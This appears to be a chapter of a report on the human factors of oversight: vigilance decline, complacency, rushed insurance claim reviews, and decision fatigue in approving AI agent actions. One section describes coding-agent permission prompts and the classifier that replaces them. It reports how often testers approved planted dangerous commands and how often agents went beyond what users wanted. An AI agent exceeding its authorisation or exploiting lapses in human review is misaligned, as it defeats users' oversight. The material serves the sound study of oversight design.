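Breaks are a remedy for the vigilance decrement, which is people's tendency to miss more rare signals the longer they watch for them. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. In the experiment he published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a clock hand that moved one step each second, and had to report when it occasionally jumped two. They missed more of these double steps after the first half hour.

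*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then, presents results from three early laboratories in which about 30 signals an hour appeared. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. Participants missed between 15% and a third of the signals while they were still fresh, and a break cannot be expected to prevent those misses.

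Teichner found in 1974 that at least half of the decline occurs within the first 15 minutes and that it is complete after 20 to 35 minutes. With very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes.

Researchers have obtained this result for more than 75 years, with both sights and sounds. Unlike many findings in psychology, it does not depend on a few famous experiments. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images and tried to spot those that stayed on the screen slightly longer than the rest. Their detection rate fell clearly over time. Few of these studies closely replicate one another, but a result that appears across so many methods is less likely to be an accident of any one of them.

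Mackworth also tested remedies for the decline. A telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This suggests that a safeguard is unlikely to work if it only tells monitors to stay alert.

The size of the decline is harder to apply to real work. A good automated system fails less often than the laboratory's thirty signals an hour, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, however long they have been watching ("Planted errors in airport screening" covers this prevalence effect). The laboratory figures are therefore a poor guide to how many failures a real monitor will miss.

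### Why people miss more as time passes

A watcher who reports fewer signals may have lost sensitivity to them or adopted a stricter criterion for reporting them. When researchers began to separate these explanations in 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that they lost sensitivity.

In 1979, Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. He found that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In other tasks, only the criterion shifts. Judi See and colleagues confirmed in a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies that sensitivity can fall, by an amount that varies with the type of task and the rate of events.

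More recent work has reopened the question of whether people lose sensitivity during a vigilance task or just become more cautious about reporting a signal. In many vigilance experiments, people almost never raise a false alarm. As they become more cautious, they miss more signals but their false alarm rate can hardly fall, and the standard formula can then register the misses as a loss of sensitivity. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* credits this argument to Thomson and colleagues (2016). *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) favors growing caution as the explanation for the task it used.

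There is also a simpler possibility, which Jerison and Pickett raised in 1963. The watcher may look away, daydream or fall asleep. Lapses of this kind are hard to distinguish from the other explanations, as the example of the reviewer in "What oversight designs assume about people, and how those assumptions are tested" can show. She caught 80% of bad outputs and wrongly flagged 5% of good ones, which gave her a sensitivity of about 2.5 and a criterion of about 0.4. Suppose she now pays no attention for a quarter of the time and works exactly as before for the rest:

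- bad outputs caught: 0.75 × 80% = 60%
- good outputs wrongly flagged: 0.75 × 5% = 3.75%
- sensitivity: z(0.60) − z(0.0375) = 0.25 + 1.78 ≈ 2.0
- criterion: −½[z(0.60) + z(0.0375)] = −½(0.25 − 1.78) ≈ 0.8

An experimenter would conclude that she had become less discerning and more cautious, although neither was true while she was paying attention.

The remedy depends on why monitors miss signals. If they have become too reluctant to report, a manager can tell them to report anything doubtful and accept more false alarms. If they have become less able to detect signals, the signals have to be clearer or come more slowly. Neither measure helps when the monitor isn't looking at all, as in Tempe. The useful safeguard there is one that detects where the person is looking.

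Psychologists also disagree about why people get worse at watching over time. The traditional view was that watching is dull but easy, and that people's attention drifts because they have too little to do. Grier et al. (2003) point to studies in which people who did vigilance tasks rated the mental workload as high. On this view, the work is both tedious and tiring, and performance declines because the task uses up the mental resources it requires.

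That explanation sounds like ego depletion, the claim that using self-control drains a limited resource, and critics have treated the two as the same. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, reject the comparison. They mean specific information-processing resources related to working memory, not a general reserve of willpower. The fall in detection has also been observed, whatever explains it. Doubts about ego depletion, whose record is discussed in "Decision fatigue and approval prompts for AI agents", are therefore no reason to doubt the vigilance decrement.

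### What a break restores

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks for people who oversee AI agents, to prevent long sessions that wear down their sharpness. They cite only Helton and Russell's study for this.

In its first experiment, 266 students watched small ovals flash on a screen every 1.2 seconds. They pressed a key when an oval appeared 25 millimetres from the centre and ignored those at 20 millimetres. After nearly two minutes, one group rested, another switched to spotting a letter among similar shapes, and a third carried on. This phase also lasted just under two minutes, and then everyone did the original task for another 53 seconds. Helton and Russell measured sensitivity as A′, which is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who makes no errors.

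| Activity during the interruption | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Slowing of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 ms |
| Letter task | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 ms |
| Original task | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 ms |

The students who rested got slightly better, and the other two groups got worse. The resulting gap between those who rested and those who carried on was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. A second experiment with 521 students added two memory tasks as interruptions and lengthened the watch. Performance afterwards was again best among those who had rested and worst among those who had carried on.

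This is good evidence that a short rest helps with a demanding visual task, but weak evidence about a programmer who supervises agents all afternoon. The task took between four and seven minutes, the targets made up almost a fifth of the ovals, and nobody had to understand what they were looking at. The experiments also cannot show how often breaks should come in a working day or how long their benefit lasts.

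Older studies provide some of the missing evidence. Besides Mackworth's half-hour break, *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment by Jenkins (1958) in which people watched for double steps on a similar clock. The group interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes showed a much smaller decline than the uninterrupted group. Mitchell and colleagues could have made a stronger case for breaks by citing these older studies.

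A break may not work if people don't know when it will end. Helton and Russell point out that they may spend it waiting for the task to restart, which also takes sustained attention, so the resting students in their study were shown a countdown. An employer who copies the idea should tell workers how long the break will last.

It is less clear whether a change of task can replace a rest. Helton and Russell found that the letter task did not restore sensitivity. Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2016) also used a visual vigilance task, but in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand* they reported benefits from both rest and a different task. Until someone explains why the results differ, organisations should not count moving staff straight from one screen to another as a break.

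### Complacency and the out-of-the-loop problem

The vigilance decrement develops within a session. Complacency comes from experience with a particular machine, so the person monitoring it can be complacent from the start of a shift.

Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the classic experiment in 1993. People in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any fault the automation missed. They caught far fewer of these failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. When they only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all of the failures.

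That last result suggests that complacency is partly a matter of priorities. People with several tasks shift attention away from the one that seems to be going well, which is often reasonable. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because someone who checks a very reliable instrument at sensible intervals will still miss an occasional fault. A monitor is complacent only if she checked less often than the risk required. That is easy to show in the Tempe case, because 26 seconds is too long to go without watching a city street. It would be much harder to show for an engineer who glances at an AI agent's log every ten minutes.

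The NTSB adds that people get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer. Making a system more reliable may still be worthwhile, but a company cannot assume that its human monitors will catch the same share of failures after each upgrade.

Even someone who notices a failure may struggle to deal with it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied this out-of-the-loop problem with a simulated navigation task in which an expert system helped people choose what to do. The amount of help ranged from none to full automation. When the system failed and everyone had to decide without it, those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than the others. They had seen the same information but understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people should keep some part in the decisions so that they can take over when the system fails.

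Lisanne Bainbridge anticipated much of this in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which both the EDPS and Mitchell and colleagues cite. She pointed out that companies automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. The EDPS uses her paper and the Tempe crash to argue that operators may not be ready to take over when they are needed. The crash supports only part of that argument. The operator was not watching, but she looked up too late for her understanding of the situation to matter much.

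### Whether more automation makes failures worse

If being out of the loop is the problem, people should recover less well from failures as the machine takes over more of the job. Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 studies. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while it worked, but when it failed, people who had had more of it did worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do.

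Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) doubted that the pattern would hold outside simple laboratory tasks. They tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator with different degrees of automation and did not find the predicted trade-off. They concluded that designers of complex plants should not rely on it.

Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the effect properly. In their view, it used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance, assessed the operators' awareness poorly and may have included too few people. They also argued that the operators' own ratings supported the effect.

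The point about numbers is serious, but it does not make the result evidence for the lumberjack effect, and the complaint about realism also remains valid. Professional operators train for failures, work in teams and know the plant, and any of these might protect them. The trade-off is well supported for people doing simplified tasks, but whether it holds for experts in their own control room is unsettled.

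Only some oversight designs depend on the outcome of this dispute. A company that limits its AI to recommendations so that staff can take over when it fails is relying on the lumberjack effect. If the effect is absent among its staff, the company gives up the benefits of further automation without making them better able to take over. A company that keeps a person in charge because the law requires it, or because the AI makes too many mistakes, does not rely on the effect.

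### Shift length, breaks and active tasks

No experiment has established how long a person should watch an AI system before a break. But if the decline is complete within 35 minutes, a two-hour limit comes far too late to prevent it, though it may still help with ordinary tiredness. When the watching is continuous and a single missed signal could be serious, a designer has grounds to replace the person watching or schedule a rest every 15 to 30 minutes, and should then check whether detection improves. A replacement has to work out what the system has been doing, so a short rest followed by a return to the same system may be better if someone else can cover the gap.

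Frequent breaks are one of the few safeguards that depend on a psychological finding. Without the vigilance decrement, there would be little reason to interrupt an alert person every half hour. The finding is strong enough to justify these breaks for people who watch continuously for brief signals. It is less relevant to someone who reads an agent's work at her own pace, since she can stop without missing anything.

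Breaks are also unlikely to cure complacency, because a rested monitor still knows that the machine hardly ever fails. Active tasks are more promising. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy, people who were briefly given manual control of an automated task noticed more of the automation's failures afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest moving overseers between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same work. A programmer, for instance, might write some of the changes she would normally leave to the agent.

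The extra activity has to be part of the work the person is supervising. People in the 1993 experiment missed failures because they had other things to do, so a side task added only to keep someone alert could make them miss more. Uber's event logging carried that risk, since the operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

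## Time pressure and insurance claims reviewed in seconds

A person who approves each decision can read and think about it only if the job leaves enough time. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had been rejecting claims in an average of 1.2 seconds each.

### How PxDx works

PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that justify each one. When a doctor bills for something on the list, software checks the billing codes against it. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who signs the denial. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

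Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, that comes to about 100 hours of work. One director denied 121,000 claims in those months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed.

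These figures are consistent with each other, but they don't show how long anyone looked at a particular claim. A doctor who signs 50 denials at once spends no separate time on each, so the average mainly shows that there was no time for individual review.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna writes that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process. Cigna adds that patients have already had their treatment, and that those who used a doctor in its network should not receive a bill. It also says the software matches codes without using algorithms or AI. But a person still has to approve the output of this automated system, so it raises the same question about oversight.

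The criticism concerns the claims that the software did not approve, so the 94% figure doesn't rebut it. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second average inaccurate but did not give another figure. They said directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

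Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified which terms of their insurance plans entitled them to payment. He also found that three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx because Cigna had not used it on their claims.

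He allowed the other three to argue that Cigna had broken its promise that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors did decide, using PxDx. Drozd rejected that reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so his ruling does not confirm the 1.2-second figure.

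By August 2026, the court had not yet decided whether the 1.2-second figure is right. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. One of the three remaining patients left the case in August, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were still questioning its witnesses, in coordination with a similar case in Connecticut. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the plaintiffs ask to represent other affected patients by 29 October 2026, with the last brief on that question due in March 2027.

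### What accuracy costs in time

People make more mistakes when they hurry. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and it is one of the most dependable findings in their field.

Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model to explain why people make more mistakes under time pressure. The model describes a choice between two answers, such as "valid" and "invalid". Evidence arrives bit by bit and moves a running total towards one answer or the other, and the person answers when the total reaches a boundary. Because the evidence is noisy, the total sometimes reaches the wrong boundary first. Someone in a hurry settles for less evidence, which moves both boundaries closer to the start and makes noise more likely to push the total to the wrong one.

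Write v for the drift (how strongly the evidence favours the right answer), s for the noise, and a for the distance from the start to each boundary. Then:

- probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))
- mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

If v and s are both 1, the model gives these results:

| Boundary (a) | Correct answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.06 |
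| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

As the boundary rises, each further gain in accuracy takes more time than the last. Halving the boundary from 1 to 0.5 cuts decision time by 70% and lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points. Doubling it from 1 to 2 makes the decision take two and a half times as long and raises accuracy by 10 points.

Extra time also helps only if the evidence distinguishes between the two answers. When v is 0, people are right half the time wherever the boundaries are, and doubling the distance to them makes decisions take four times as long. Similarly, a medical director who sees only the mismatched codes learns nothing about the patient that the software has not already used, however long she looks.

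A machine's suggestion can enter the model as a head start for one of the answers. If a wrong suggestion moves the starting point a quarter of a unit towards the wrong boundary, accuracy falls from 88% to 79% with boundaries at 1, and from 73% to 46% with boundaries at 0.5. If suggestions work like this, hurried people should be much more vulnerable to wrong ones.

The model is only a rough guide to case review. Psychologists mostly use it for choices that take a second or two, have only two answers, and are based on evidence that arrives steadily, such as judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. A claims reviewer has to look for the evidence, may find the decisive line on page nine of a file, and can ask for more information. The model gives a reason to expect that more time will help and that each extra minute will help less, but we can't use it to calculate how many minutes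 a file needs.

### Experiments with AI advice

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* tested the prediction about hurried people directly. In the 2024 experiment, time pressure made people with AI advice slightly less accurate. They were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong, and less likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. Greater trust in the AI would explain only the second change. Time pressure seems to have made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

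An experiment with 28 pathology experts had a more mixed result. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own, sometimes under a time limit. According to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), they gave the AI's estimate an average weight of 0.55 with the time limit and 0.49 without, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the estimate) to 1 (adopting it).

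*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which appears to analyse the same experiment, counted how often a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above or below 25. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This kind of over-reliance was about as frequent with the time limit as without it, but the time limit made the resulting errors larger.

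The equal rates are weak evidence that time pressure is harmless, because each condition had only about 20 reversals, too few to rule out a rise of three or four percentage points. The 7% rate also understates the risk that a wrong suggestion will overturn a correct judgement, because the 560 assessments include cases where this error could not occur (the AI was right or the expert's first judgement was wrong).

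The experts' average confidence was almost the same with the time limit (3.63) as without it (3.65). A hospital should not assume that its staff will notice when they need more time.

Giving people a reason to slow down may not be enough either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer but, if anything, deferred more to wrong advice. In the 2024 experiment, participants who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, with little effect on how well they used it. But these people chose how long to take and may have taken longest over the decisions they found hardest, so the results don't show what would happen if a company required everyone to take more time.

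The evidence that time pressure reduces accuracy is much stronger than the evidence that it increases over-reliance on AI. The evidence on over-reliance comes from a few recent experiments that used different tasks and measures.

### Whether hurried people are more generous

Psychologists have also linked time pressure to cooperation. In a 2012 study by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, players in anonymous groups of four each decided how much money to put into a common project. Those who had to decide quickly contributed more than those who had to wait. This fitted Rand's view that cooperation is a habit people learn in daily life and may abandon once they stop to calculate.

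Samantha Bouwmeester and Peter Verkoeijen of Erasmus University Rotterdam proposed a large replication, published as *Registered Replication Report* (2017), that combined 21 preregistered studies. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that time pressure had little or no effect on cooperation when the researchers counted every participant.

The original study excluded people who did not keep to the time limits. When the replication team did the same, they found a gap of 10.37 percentage points, compared with 15.31 in the original. They concluded that these exclusions probably caused the gap and that time pressure itself had no effect.

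Excluding people who answer late can make time pressure appear to increase generosity even when it has no effect. Suppose an experiment has a hurried group and a group told to wait before answering. Each has 50 generous people, who contribute 80% of their money, and 50 cautious people, who contribute 40%. Time pressure changes nobody's contribution, so both groups average 60%. But in the hurried group, 40 of the generous people and only 20 of the cautious people answer within the limit. If the experimenter excludes everyone who was late, that group's average rises to 67%. The other group stays at 60%, because waiting is easy and nobody is excluded.

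A claims department can therefore expect hurried reviewers to make more mistakes, but has no good reason to expect them to be kinder to patients. The evidence on time pressure differs by outcome, so the general claim that it "affects people" is too broad to rely on.

Studies of review times in a company's records have the same selection problem. Difficult claims take longer and reviewers get more of them wrong, so slow reviews may look less accurate than fast ones even if extra time helps. A researcher can use the records to show that reviews were too fast for anyone to have read the files, but would need other evidence to show that slower reviews would have been better.

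### What a minimum review time can secure

A rule against reviewing claims in 1.2 seconds does not depend on any psychological finding, because nobody can read a diagnosis, a procedure and a coverage policy that fast. The speed-accuracy trade-off matters for deciding between, say, two minutes and ten, but research on simple choices does not establish how long a reviewer needs.

Spending two minutes on each of the 300,000 denials would have taken 10,000 hours instead of 100, or about two months of full-time work for 30 doctors. The added cost could be the rule's main effect. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed PxDx, told ProPublica that cheap claims had cost more to review than to pay. Even if the doctors' judgement did not improve, an insurer that had to use their time on every denial might pay more claims, including some for tests that patients did not need.

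A minimum review time can't make reviewers pay attention, because they can leave a claim open and do something else until the timer runs out. Repeated approvals cause other problems ("Decision fatigue and approval prompts for AI agents"). If managers keep rewarding speed, the minimum may also become the usual time for every claim. Cigna sent its directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, and Australia's Robodebt scheme had processing targets ("Whether an overseer can refuse"). Reid and colleagues recommend a limit on caseload, which at least lets reviewers spend less time on easy claims and more on hard ones.

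A longer review does not necessarily correct bad reasoning either. Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through Cigna, appealed after the company refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer examined his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

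An insurer could test whether a minimum review time works by randomly assigning claims to different time allowances and having independent doctors recheck a sample with the full patient file. Random assignment would keep difficult claims from being concentrated in the slow reviews. The insurer could not rely on appeals to reveal the mistakes, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

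## Decision fatigue and approval prompts for AI agents

A programmer who supervises an AI agent makes small decisions all afternoon, because the agent asks for approval before each step that could do damage. She nearly always says yes. Several writers on oversight attribute her quick approvals to fatigue. Rest would help if they are right, but not if she has stopped reading the prompts because they never turn out to matter.

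### How a coding agent asks for permission

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Given a request such as "fix the login bug", it searches the project's files, edits some of them and runs commands to test the result. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally asked by default before writing any file or running any command. The programmer could approve the step, refuse it, or choose not to be asked again about commands of that kind.

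Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), which attributes people's lapses in attention to "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. About half of command-line users had also written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

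A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 were harmless. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the researchers were measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

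Those figures are worrying for anyone who relies on approval prompts. Testers who read only one prompt in six, and recognised four in five of the dangerous commands they read, would score about 13.6%. But the testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not hurt their own projects, so developers may do better at work. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. And because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of people, and those who got through 50 prompts may include more people who click through quickly.

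Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, replaces most of these approval prompts with a classifier, a model that assesses whether each action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias its decision. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reasons about them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

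Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

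In auto mode, the programmer monitors the agent instead of approving its actions, so she depends on the classifier to flag problems. Whether this change is worthwhile depends partly on why people approve carelessly and whether anything short of replacing them as approvers would help.

### What the fatigue explanation cites

Reid and colleagues write that repeated approval requests cause decision fatigue, which reduces scrutiny until review becomes a reflex. They call this one of several "well-studied mechanisms", but neither of the two works they cite for the group is about decision fatigue. One is a 1997 article on how people use and misuse automation, and the other is a 2022 literature review on over-reliance on AI.

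Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, recommending breaks, rotation and shifts because of "the physiological inevitability of fatigue", a phrase for which they give no source. They cite four sources for "approval fatigue". The first is Anthropic's post, which gives the 93% figure and the name but no test of whether tiredness is the cause. The second is a paper on how attackers could exploit AI agents. The third is an online encyclopedia of coding patterns, and their reference list notes that the site does not identify its author. The fourth is a 2013 study of boredom, a problem of having too little to do, among people who supervised several unmanned vehicles.

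Repeated citation has made approval fatigue look better established than it is. Nobody in this chain compared rested approvers with tired ones.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, goes further and calculates how many of an agent's actions should go to a person. He labelled 125 actions by hand, had a language model score the risk of the less obvious ones, and simulated a reviewer who tires. If n is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

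- reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C) once n exceeds C, but never less than 0.2

The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable until it reaches its capacity, C. With a capacity of 25 reviews, its reliability falls to 70% at the 40th review and to the floor of 20% at the 65th, and it never recovers.

Under these assumptions, sending everything to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. The best rate was 64% for a capacity of 10 and 72% for a capacity of 50. Turan says this result follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about real people. He counts 83 of the 125 actions, or 66%, as dangerous, so it is unsurprising that the best policy sends about that share to a person. In ordinary use, where nearly every command is harmless, the best rate would probably be far lower.

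His model does show that extra prompts can make oversight worse if they lower the reviewer's attention. That conclusion would hold for any cause of declining attention, including boredom and habit. Only experiments on people can show what causes the decline.

### Ego depletion and its replications

The scientific version of the fatigue explanation comes from ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and three colleagues sat hungry students in front of freshly baked chocolate cookies and a bowl of radishes. Some could eat the cookies, while others had to resist them and eat radishes. When the students then tried to solve an impossible puzzle, the radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes and the cookie eaters after about 19.

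Many similar experiments followed, and psychologists derived the concept of decision fatigue from the same idea. If each choice uses up willpower, someone who has made many choices should fall back on whatever is easiest.

A 2010 meta-analysis of nearly 200 tests estimated the average effect of depletion at d = 0.62. If that were right, a depleted person would do worse than a fresh one about 67 times in 100. Other researchers then argued that publication bias had inflated the estimate and that the true effect might be close to zero.

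Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis coordinated a preregistered replication in 2016, with 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. In a task meant to deplete self-control, participants pressed a key for words that contained the letter "e", unless another vowel was close by. They then did a second task that required self-control. The effect of depletion on the second task was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15, which is compatible with no effect and far below the earlier estimate of 0.62.

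Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, another leading proponent, replied that the first task had not depleted anyone. In the older version, people spent several minutes crossing out every "e" before the rule changed, so they had a habit to overcome. The replication left out that stage. The objection was reasonable, but it would have carried more weight if proponents had made it before seeing the results.

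Vohs then led a larger test, published in 2021, in which 36 laboratories each used one of two procedures chosen to deplete self-control. Among 3,531 participants, the effect was d = 0.06 and not statistically significant. When the researchers included the participants their rules had excluded, the effect rose to 0.08 and became significant. Even at 0.08, a depleted person would do worse than a fresh one only about 52 times in 100.

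Baumeister and colleagues still defended the theory in 2024, arguing that longer and more tiring tasks do produce the effect. They may be right about some of those tasks, but two large collaborations found almost no effect, so an oversight designer can't take the original finding for granted.

Ego depletion's failure to replicate doesn't settle whether decision fatigue exists, because long mental work might change decisions for other reasons. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) suggest one in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. Thinking takes effort, which may feel more burdensome when people are tired, so they may gather less information and rely more on what they already believe. A tired programmer who believes that commands are usually safe would then approve more of them. This explanation doesn't assume that willpower gets used up, and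 it can be tested on people at work.

### The parole judges

The most famous evidence for decision fatigue in real work comes from Israeli parole hearings. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who took two meal breaks a day. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. After a break, the rate returned to about 65%. The researchers proposed that tired judges fall back on the easier choice of leaving the prisoner where he is.

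That reading requires the order of cases to be unrelated to their merits, but Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that the two were related. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and within each group the prisoners without lawyers usually came last. Those prisoners won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern persisted after they controlled for legal representation.

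Andreas Glöckner showed in 2016 that the timing of the breaks could also produce much of the decline in favourable rulings. These rulings took longer, about 7 minutes on average compared with 5 for refusals. A judge who can tell from the file that a case will be long may prefer not to start it just before lunch.

A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a session lasts 20 minutes, a grant takes 7 minutes and a refusal 5, and exactly half of all prisoners deserve parole. The judge never tires and never makes a mistake, but takes her break early if the next case won't fit. Working through every possible sequence gives these results:

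| Place in the session | Share of requests granted |
|---|---|
| First | 50% |
| Second | 50% |
| Third | 43% |
| Fourth | 0% |

A session has time for a fourth case only if the first three are quick refusals, and the five minutes left are enough only for another refusal. After the break, the approval rate returns to 50%. A plot of these rulings would seem to show judges growing harsher until they ate.

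Glöckner concluded from his simulations that the original study had overestimated the effect, but they don't prove that the real judges were immune to fatigue. Given the overestimate and the ordering problem, nobody can say how much of the decline fatigue explains. The study is still used as evidence, however. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, published in 2026, bases decision fatigue on Baumeister's theory and presents the parole hearings as a demonstration of it.

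Even if the judges were tired, their behaviour would be an awkward model for approval prompts, because they supposedly became more likely to say no, whereas programmers approve the prompts. Proponents can explain both by saying that tired people take the easy option, but they must then specify which option is easy before looking at the data. Andersson and colleagues complain that researchers in this field seldom do this.

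### Two studies of telephone nurses

Nurses on a telephone helpline are a better test because they take whichever call comes next. In *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), Julia Allan and colleagues studied about 4,000 calls taken by 150 nurses at Scotland's NHS 24 helpline. They recorded whether the nurse arranged for the caller to see another health professional that day, which is the safest choice but uses up appointments.

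The odds of such a referral rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the effect on the referral rate depends on where it starts. If a nurse refers 30% of callers just after a break:

- her starting odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43
- after ten calls, they are 0.43 × 1.055¹⁰ = 0.43 × 1.71 = 0.73
- her referral rate is then 0.73 / 1.73 = 42%

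The confidence interval for the 5.5% runs from 2.2% to 8.8%, which would put the rate after ten calls between 35% and 50%. Ten calls is longer than the usual stretch between breaks, though. On average the odds rose by 49% from one break to the next, which would take the rate from 30% to 39%, still a large enough increase to matter to a health service.

Andersson and colleagues tested the idea at a similar Swedish service in a registered report, having used earlier data to decide where to look for an effect. They predicted that tired nurses would rate callers as more urgent and would more often choose their usual rating for that type of complaint. The second behavior is closer to that of a programmer who clicks "yes" from habit.

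The study's best comparison used the early afternoon, when two shifts overlap. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for little more than half an hour and taken about four. Both groups were answering calls from the same queue, so differences between patients could not easily explain a difference in the nurses' decisions.

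The morning nurses' urgency ratings were higher by only d = 0.05, with an interval from just below zero to 0.10. Their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7% higher, with an interval from 6% lower to 20% higher. In a separate comparison of calls before and after breaks, both differences were slightly opposite to what decision fatigue predicts. In each of the four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

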